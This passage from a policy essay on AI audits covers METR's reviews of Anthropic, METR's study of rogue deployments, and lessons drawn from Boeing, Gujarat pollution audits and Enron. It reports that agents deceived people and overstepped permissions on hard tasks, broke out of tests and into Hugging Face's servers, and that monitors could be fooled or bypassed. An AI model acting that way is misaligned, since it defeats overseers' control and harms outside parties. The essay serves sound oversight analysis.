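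Despite these serious doubts about the evidence that Opus 4 was well-behaved, METR accepted the overall conclusion, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage. The second reason was reasonable in 2025, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

METR's review resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and the documents it used, but was closer to AAL-1 in how much it depended on Anthropic's statements. A developer that set out to mislead METR could probably have done so, though there's no sign that Anthropic tried.

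In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time it received five passages that the public version left out and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) again agreed with the company's conclusion, which for this model was that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more like it.

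METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record includes only faults that someone noticed and reported, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### METR's study of four companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR made its own assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than reviewing one company's argument about particular models. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

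METR's *Progress Report* (2026) bases its assessment of the agents' abilities on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of how they used agents internally. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

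To find out whether agents would try anything harmful, METR relied more on actual incidents than on benchmarks that measure a model's tendency to misbehave, to which it gave little weight. The incidents came from public reports, its own tests and private disclosures by the companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios.

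METR also examined whether the companies would catch such an attempt. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Because current models plan in writing that monitors can read, METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

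METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This statement is much more useful than "low risk" because it specifies the event and what would stop it, and includes a warning that it may soon be out of date. METR says its broader access let it set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. For risks from misaligned models, it also thinks repeating such company-wide assessments is much more promising than examining one model at its launch.

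But METR still relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable, and on what they told it about their monitoring and incidents. METR describes testing monitoring from the inside only at Anthropic, so it presumably relied more on the other three companies' own accounts of their monitoring. The reassuring half of the finding also depends on models having to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. The models METR studied did have to, but GPT-6 Astra can do much more without writing anything down, so the argument is weaker for newer models.

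### What a certificate could say

After a successful audit, the developer of the June system might like to announce: "This model is safe." Suppose the auditors had three weeks, sent the system 10,000 requests taken from real conversations with its predecessor, and used the grader that catches 80% of harmful answers. If they found nothing wrong, they could sign something like this:

> From 1 to 21 June we tested the checkpoint named in the annex, with the instructions, filters and tools listed there. We sent it 10,000 requests drawn at random from recent use of the previous model and detected no harmful answers. Allowing for harmful answers our grader misses, we are 95% confident that the model gives them to fewer than 4 in 10,000 requests of this kind. Ten skilled people also spent two weeks trying to get help with biological weapons and cyberattacks and did not succeed, though others might.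 The model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, and we do not know how often it recognised one without saying so. We relied on the developer's account of how it trained the model, and we did not examine its other models or the security of its weights. This statement of limited assurance expires on 30 September, or earlier if the developer replaces the checkpoint, adds a tool or loosens a filter.

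Unlike the statement "this model is safe", the certificate limits its claim to the configuration the auditors tested, the dangers they tested for, and a stated period. At 1.2 billion requests a week, it would also still allow about 450,000 harmful answers, whereas most people would take "safe" to mean that harmful answers almost never happen.

Accountants describe an expectations gap, and one of its causes in AI audits is that people assume an audit covers whatever worries them. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report is about sabotage by the model itself. METR mentions in a footnote that Anthropic's report didn't try to cover political bias or the danger that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Someone who read that an independent reviewer had agreed the risk was low could easily think the report covered both.

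Another cause is vague wording. METR doesn't attach a probability to "low", so one reader might take it to mean a one in a thousand chance and another one in a million, which is a large difference when the risk is a catastrophe. Auditors may have good reason not to give a number, since nobody knows how to calculate one reliably. But they could at least say what would change their minds, as METR asked Anthropic to do more clearly in Anthropic's own report.

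Qualifications also get lost when other people report an audit's result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, warn at the top that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". A headline has no room for those warnings, and it may not have room for both halves of a mixed finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A supporter or a critic of the company could quote one half of that finding accurately and leave out the other.

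In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very hard to make sure we can learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the settings where it was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, thinks evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex.

Clearer reports can narrow the gap between what people expect from an audit and what it can establish, but they can't close it, because people want a guarantee that nobody can give. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions with any reservations, and reasoning. They also want it to list what the auditors left out and why, including anything the company refused to show them. They think auditors should count a refusal against the company if it had no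 good reason, as financial auditors do.

Stating the level will help only if people know what it means, and they could easily mistake "AAL-1" for the top grade when it is the lowest. Auditors should probably put the audit's limits in the sentence that people are most likely to repeat. "Outside testers found no serious problems in three weeks" would fit in a headline, and the June auditors could defend it.

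## What can a company's own auditors be trusted to do?

Internal auditors are employees who examine their company's work instead of producing it. They can start with the access that outsiders spend months negotiating. When METR asked Anthropic in 2025 how it had trained Claude, Anthropic first answered too confidently, and its staff had to go back and check. An internal auditor could have gone straight to the training records. But the company also pays its internal auditors, decides what they examine, and can fire them.

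### The case for auditing from inside

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems and development processes so well. One would expect this view from a group that represents developers, but it is hard to dispute. Someone who has worked beside a model's engineers for six months knows which tests gave odd results and who asked for a looser filter.

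Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a plan for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They point out that outside auditors usually arrive after a product's release, when it may already have hurt people, and can't see how the company made its decisions. An internal audit can start before there is a model to test.

Their plan has five stages. At the hypothetical developer, the auditors would start in January by asking what the product is for and whom it could harm. They would then work out who is building it and who can approve what, and collect the documents that record those choices. Next they would test the system, concentrating on the most likely or most serious failures. Finally they would compare the results with the company's stated principles and recommend releasing the product, fixing it or abandoning it.

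Problems are easier to fix when auditors start early. If the auditors learn in February that the training data includes detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, the engineers can remove those pages before the model has learned much from them. If an outside auditor finds the same pages in June, removing their influence would mean repeating months of training, and the company will probably add a filter instead.

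Internal auditors can also work faster. The developer changes a filter every four or five days, and an employee can check each change the same day, without needing a new contract or a secure account.

Internal auditors can also have the power to stop work. An outside auditor can write a damning report, but somebody inside the company has to cancel the launch. A company can let its own auditors hold a release until a named executive overrules them in writing, which at least records who took the risk.

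The Forum accepts, however, that a developer may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects, which presumably include nuclear weapons. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their company's interests and have to work at staying objective.

### Builders, testers and auditors

Most of what AI companies call internal safety testing is not an internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, divides responsibility for risk among three groups. At an AI developer, engineers build and run the system, safety staff set limits and test against them, and internal auditors check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs.

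Suppose the developer's safety staff give the June checkpoint 200 hacking exercises and report that it solved none. An internal auditor would check how the staff reached and reported that result, rather than simply rerun the exercises. They would ask whether the testers used the checkpoint that the company is about to release, how many attempts they allowed, whether they threw out any runs, and whether anybody objected to a conclusion that appears in the summary as unanimous.

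The testers can't review their own work well, because they chose the tests and wrote the summary. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults that reviewers find in safety arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or using the data that support a conclusion and dismissing the rest. It also says repeating a company's tests often reveals small but important mistakes in how the company ran or scored them. A colleague from another department could find many of these problems as well as an outsider could, if they were free to look.

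That freedom depends on whom the auditors report to. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that auditors should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. If the head of research sets the launch date and also decides the chief auditor's bonus, the chief auditor has a reason to overlook problems just before the launch. Schuett warns that management can still capture the auditors, and that they can only find problems they are skilled enough to recognise.

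OpenAI's arrangements in 2025 fell short of this. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that the company had put all its safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. OpenAI said the rotation balances continuity with fresh perspectives. It also means that a leader who blocks a launch may need a new job from the same company when the term ends.

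Management can also reassign safety staff. In July 2024, OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry as head of preparedness, the team that tracked catastrophic risks, and gave him a job on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. His successor left the post the following year for healthcare work. There is no evidence that either man had delivered an unwelcome finding, and OpenAI said Madry would still work on safety.

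### Companies that stopped themselves

The best evidence for trusting internal checks comes from 2026, when developers several times held back work that would have made them money. In late September, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. No law required this, but in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

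Both leading developers also paused some training. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Anthropic said at the end of that month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

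These decisions were costly, which makes them more believable than a favourable test result. But a company that calls its own model too risky to release also tells investors that the model is powerful, so the decisions may have cost it less than they seem to.

Most of these pauses also came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's August pause followed a July attack in which a large group of its agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Of these cases, only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra clearly shows internal testing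 working as intended, because a bad result led to the launch being cancelled.

OpenAI has since built better monitors. In late October it said that when it replayed the Hugging Face attack, the new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what the attack looked like, so the monitors' record on the next unfamiliar attack will be more informative.

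OpenAI also decided for itself when its repairs were good enough to resume. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

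### Launch dates and a dropped pledge

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

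In April 2025 the Financial Times had already reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for standard tests, which a computer can run overnight, but less so for finding out what a skilled user can get a model to do. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

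A company can protect its testers from this sort of pressure by promising in advance what it will do if they find a danger. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would pause if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. Under the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

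Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone. The new policy relies more on publishing risk reports and safety plans. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

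Anthropic's argument is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if its rivals take its customers and researchers. But at most one company can have a significant lead at a time, so if every developer agreed to pause only when it had such a lead, no more than one would have to stop, and in a close race none would.

The change also weakens Anthropic's internal auditors. Under the old policy, an auditor who showed that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards could cite a rule that set the next step. Now the company's leaders can accept the finding and continue because of what a competitor is doing. Anthropic paused some training six months after the change, so it is still willing to stop, but it decides case by case.

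### Boeing's delegated engineers

Aviation shows what can happen when a manufacturer's employees help certify its products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to check compliance on its behalf. Under the arrangement Boeing joined in 2009, its managers chose and supervised these engineers. Before then, many such engineers had dealt directly with the FAA.

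The FAA delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, to Boeing, and it delegated more as the project went on. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let it move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

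The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the agency didn't hear of it.

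The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these engineers, in which 39% said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The internal check therefore worked, giving Boeing's management a warning two years before the first crash.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the engineers a manufacturer chooses and provide advisers they can talk to directly. The law forbids managers from interfering with these engineers, protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems, and requires the FAA to review new safety-critical features before delegating work on them. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation still left room for retaliation through pay and the order of layoffs.

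Boeing's engineers had a formal duty to a regulator and still came under pressure. An AI company's internal auditors usually answer only to the company, so they have less protection. The reforms suggest that it could help to give an outside body a say in who does the auditing, let the auditors contact it directly, and penalize managers who interfere.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

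Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and had been pressing developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team who had campaigned for slower AI development.

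The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. On 1 September, the news site The Information had published an article on the secret design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI suspected that the three researchers had leaked information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with its investigation. OpenAI's security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. A week later, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

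OpenAI says it fired the safety team members for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports OpenAI's claims that each had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said using Signal was against its rules but wasn't the only reason for the firings. It has not published the details.

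All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, although he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says the company told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and says she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

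Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Developers have secrets worth protecting, and when Anthropic gave METR's staff broad access in October, it too excluded the design of its models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of OpenAI because of its record, but accepts that a company with good reasons might be unable to publish them. OpenAI's case rests on an internal investigation whose evidence no outsider has examined, and its safety findings have the same weakness.

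The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. Suppose five employees know about a fault, and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is then 97%. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 10%, the combined chance drops to 41%. It could be lower still in practice, because fear spreads among colleagues.

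Outside auditors depend on these employees too. METR interviewed only one Anthropic employee before publishing its 2025 review, and would have learned less if that employee had been frightened. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research agreed in November to work inside OpenAI on the condition that it not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

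In their open letter, the three asked OpenAI to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Written rules would take little effort and would help both sides. Employees would know in advance what was forbidden, and the company could show which rule somebody had broken.

In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to explain what the three people it had fired had shared and why that justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until there is independent oversight, although OpenAI had said six days earlier that training had already resumed.

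### Which findings can stand alone

An internal audit is most believable when its finding goes against the company's interest. If a developer cancels a launch because its own staff say the model isn't ready, no outside auditor needs to confirm the finding. A finding that the model is safe is harder to trust, because the company makes money from it and the public can't tell whether any of the staff disagreed.

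| Finding | Can an internal audit support it alone? | Outside check needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model isn't ready for release | Yes | None before stopping |
| A filter or server has developed a fault | Yes, to start repairs | A later review of what happened and whom it affected |
| Staff followed the release procedure | Yes, for the company's own directors | A sample of the records and interviews with staff |
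| The tests measured the right danger | Only in part | Specialists who repeat some tests and design others |
| The company has fixed the flaws it found | Only in part | A new attempt to exploit them |
| The remaining risk to the public is acceptable | No | A reviewer who doesn't profit from the launch |
| Employees can report problems safely | No | Confidential interviews, including with people who have left |

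Findings about procedure need the least outside checking. If internal auditors keep good records, an outsider can check forty approvals in a few days and, if those are in order, trust the rest more. Outsiders should spend most of their time on the tests and the judgement about remaining risk, because a company can fully follow its own procedure there and still get the answer it wanted.

Outside auditors should interview employees early in an audit. The two people who emailed OpenAI's executives knew about the poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, and an auditor who had spoken to them in confidence could have learned about it from them.

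## Is an outside auditor independent if the company pays?

Outside auditors can report a fault without risking a job at the developer, but the developer normally picks the auditor, pays the bill, and decides whether to hire the auditor again. If the hypothetical developer pays $500,000 for an audit of its June system and dislikes the report, it can hire another firm for all later audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can also substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers, and what anyone publishes about it.

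### Five threats from the accountants' code

Companies have paid the accountants who audit them for more than a century, and the profession's international code of ethics sorts the dangers into five kinds: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, illustrates them with an accounting director whose chief executive may be paying bribes to enter a foreign market. All five could also affect the audit of the June system.

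Self-interest is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. The auditor might earn 40% of its income from the developer, own shares in it, or employ testers who hope to work there. Another threat is self-review, where an auditor checks its own work. If the developer pays a firm to design its biological weapons filter and later has the same firm test it, a bad result would show that the firm designed the filter badly.

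Advocacy means promoting the client's position. An auditor's director might tell a parliamentary committee that the developer's safety framework is a model for the industry, then have to judge whether the framework works. Familiarity is a milder problem. Testers who have worked with the developer's safety team for four years and like them may accept an explanation they would have questioned in their first month.

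A developer can intimidate an auditor without openly threatening it. For example, the developer's lawyers might mention, a week before launch, that the draft report seems to contain confidential information and that the contract has a penalty clause.

According to IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), accountants must address a threat to their independence when it is too serious, for instance by ending the interest or relationship that causes it. They must also consider what a reasonable and informed outsider would think. This is a good test, but it's hard to apply to AI audits while most contracts are private.

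### An evaluator who charges nothing

The accountants' list does not include dependence on access as a separate item. Most countries legally require large companies to show their accounts to an auditor, but an AI evaluator usually sees an unreleased model only because the developer agreed to it.

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind two recent state laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her without naming the evaluators, so this is second-hand evidence. It's still easy to believe, because an evaluator that loses access to a leading model can't get that model anywhere else, while it can look for another customer if it loses a $500,000 contract.

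An evaluator might soften its report only slightly, by writing "we found no evidence of sabotage" when "we had two days to look for sabotage" would be more informative, or by leaving out a worrying result because the test ended early. Developers can also influence the result before the evaluator writes the report. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, observes in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the amount of access an evaluator gets can shape its whole method. An evaluator without the model's weights can't run tests that need them, so its report will have no bad results from those tests.

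SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks for funding to cover its costs in some of its work for companies and takes no money in the rest. It discloses which arrangement applied. That's useful, but SecureBio needs the developer's permission for access whether or not it is paid. Readers would learn more if evaluators also disclosed how often developers had refused them access, and whether they were given access again after publishing criticism.

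Evaluators do publish critical findings. In June 2026, METR reported on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI still let it investigate the Hugging Face attack that summer. Depending on OpenAI for access hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism, though outsiders can't tell whether METR or any other evaluator has left something out.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator.

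The plants chose and paid the auditors, and almost nobody checked the auditors' work, although the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

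Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to new rules and left the other 240 under the existing ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of honest work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund began paying auditors by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for those whose readings were furthest from the colleges' to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

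Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the actual pollution in the smoke and water from both groups of plants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
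| Share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | About 5.4% |
| Smoke readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 85% of all readings met the legal limit, while the colleges found that about 56% did. For smoke particles, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, and the colleges found 59%. The auditors most often reported a result slightly below the limit, which is less likely to attract attention than a perfect score.

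The new rules in Gujarat cut false passes by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants they were randomly assigned to. Changing the auditors' incentives was enough to change most of what they reported, although Duflo and colleagues note that other researchers had suggested auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

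About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of it was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made the cuts. They also faced the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator often closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a very large violation but seldom for a small one.

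The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that some parts wouldn't work alone. A central fund is little use if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and higher pay without repeat measurements might only increase auditors' profits from the same false reports.

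In 2015, Gujarat adopted part of the reform package statewide. Software now assigns auditors at random, and according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the rules require someone to double-check their work. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. So the state lets a company fund its own audit as long as the company has no say in who does it or what it costs.

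### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

The Gujarat auditors were qualified and risked losing their licences, yet they filed false reports, and this mostly stopped once clients no longer chose their auditors. There is no obvious reason why people who test language models would be less sensitive to pressure from a client who chooses them.

Repeat measurements should work even better for AI in one way. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, so an engineering college that visits ten days later may get a different reading even if the first auditor was honest. But a developer can keep an exact copy of the June checkpoint, and a second evaluator can rerun a fifth of the tests on it with the same settings. If the first auditor reported 0 failures in 10,000 requests and the second finds 30 in 2,000 of those same requests, someone needs to explain the discrepancy.

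But in Gujarat, any competent laboratory could measure smoke particles against the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An AI auditor has to judge whether a model could help build a weapon if somebody tried hard enough to make it. If an unusually skilled auditor gets the June model to write working attack code and the second evaluator can't, a bonus for matching the second evaluator would punish the better auditor. Any bonus would have to reward finding dangers that other people can confirm, such as an attack they can rerun, and that still wouldn't identify an auditor who didn't look very hard.

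AI auditors would also have far fewer clients than the auditors in Gujarat, where several dozen firms shared hundreds of plants and one team could audit up to fifteen a year. If a team falsified all fifteen reports and each had a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one visit would be 96%. For an AI auditor that falsified reports for two clients a year, it would be 36%. With so few audits, somebody should recheck part of every one.

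Random assignment also needs a list of auditors who can do the work, and for the most specialised tests the list might have two or three names. It takes months to learn how a developer trains and runs its models, so an auditor replaced every year would spend much of its time catching up. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for this reason, and three years seems sensible for AI.

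Some of the Gujarat auditors seem to have invented readings, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators have done this. If the AI evaluators' problem is mostly cautious wording and tests they never got to run, the same reform would probably help less.

### Enron's auditor and the rating agencies

Concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep a famous auditor honest. Arthur Andersen was among the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also done internal audit work for Enron, and many of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen. When Andersen partner Carl Bass objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen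 took him off the account.

Andersen therefore faced nearly every threat on the accountants' list at once, and the prospect of ruin didn't make it stand up to Enron. Its clients later left, a court convicted it of obstructing justice for destroying documents, and the firm had collapsed long before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Large accounting firms may now be less likely to face ruin. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, argues that governments have deliberately avoided putting them out of business because so few are left. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he gives the $745,000 fine for accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, as an example of a weak penalty.

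Credit rating agencies did more damage. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. Many of the top-rated securities later failed.

Duflo and colleagues summarise research showing how payment affected credit ratings. At one agency, staff who monitored securities after the sale judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency had staff who could see the problem. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

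A credit rating agency could earn fees on inaccurate ratings for years before the loans failed. AI auditors would face a similar delay between a bad judgement and its consequences, and an auditor that misses a dangerous ability may never find out. The developer could replace the model within months, and anyone who used the ability to commit a crime would keep quiet.

### Should governments license private verifiers?

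Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants governments to organise a market of private verifiers. As Scholl describes the proposal, a government would set standards for outcomes, such as how well a system must resist misuse, and license independent organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that earned a certificate would get partial protection from certain lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure the standards were met could lose its licence.

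Freedman thinks this would separate technical facts from political choices. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would measure the risk. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a related plan in 2023, in which licensed private regulators could also impose penalties on developers. Both plans rely on competition between private verifiers, who can win customers by inventing better or cheaper tests. A government department may be slow to learn new testing methods.

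Scholl expects the developers who hire verifiers to look for one that is quick, cheap and no stricter than the licence requires. Banks did the same with the rating agencies, which also had government approval. People who buy buildings want strict fire rules because they don't want to die in a fire, but some companies that buy AI may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, especially if the harm would fall on strangers. Fathom's version also leaves out the penalties in Hadfield and Clark's plan, so a verifier's main sanction is to refuse a certificate and lose the client.

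He also sees a problem with having a government assign verifiers at random. Developers couldn't shop for a lenient one, but verifiers would no longer have to compete, and competition was the main reason for having a market.

Auditors in Gujarat couldn't compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A licensing body could partly address the problem in a similar way, by giving more assignments to verifiers who find real faults that others missed. This would keep some competition, but verifiers would try to please the licensing body rather than the companies they audit. It depends on whether the licensing body can recognise good work, which is harder when the audit covers a language model than when it measures smoke.

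Scholl's argument is therefore strong against any scheme in which developers pick their own verifier, but much weaker against licensing itself. California has begun to set standards for verification organisations, so the choice of scheme is already a practical question.

### Who could do the work?

Accounting firms are used to checking organisations against written rules and signing their names to the result. They are so large that a $500,000 contract wouldn't matter much to them. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times about an Illinois law that will require annual audits from 2028, expect these firms to hire the technical staff they lack, but think the difficult part will be fitting knowledge of advanced models into auditing methods built for other things.

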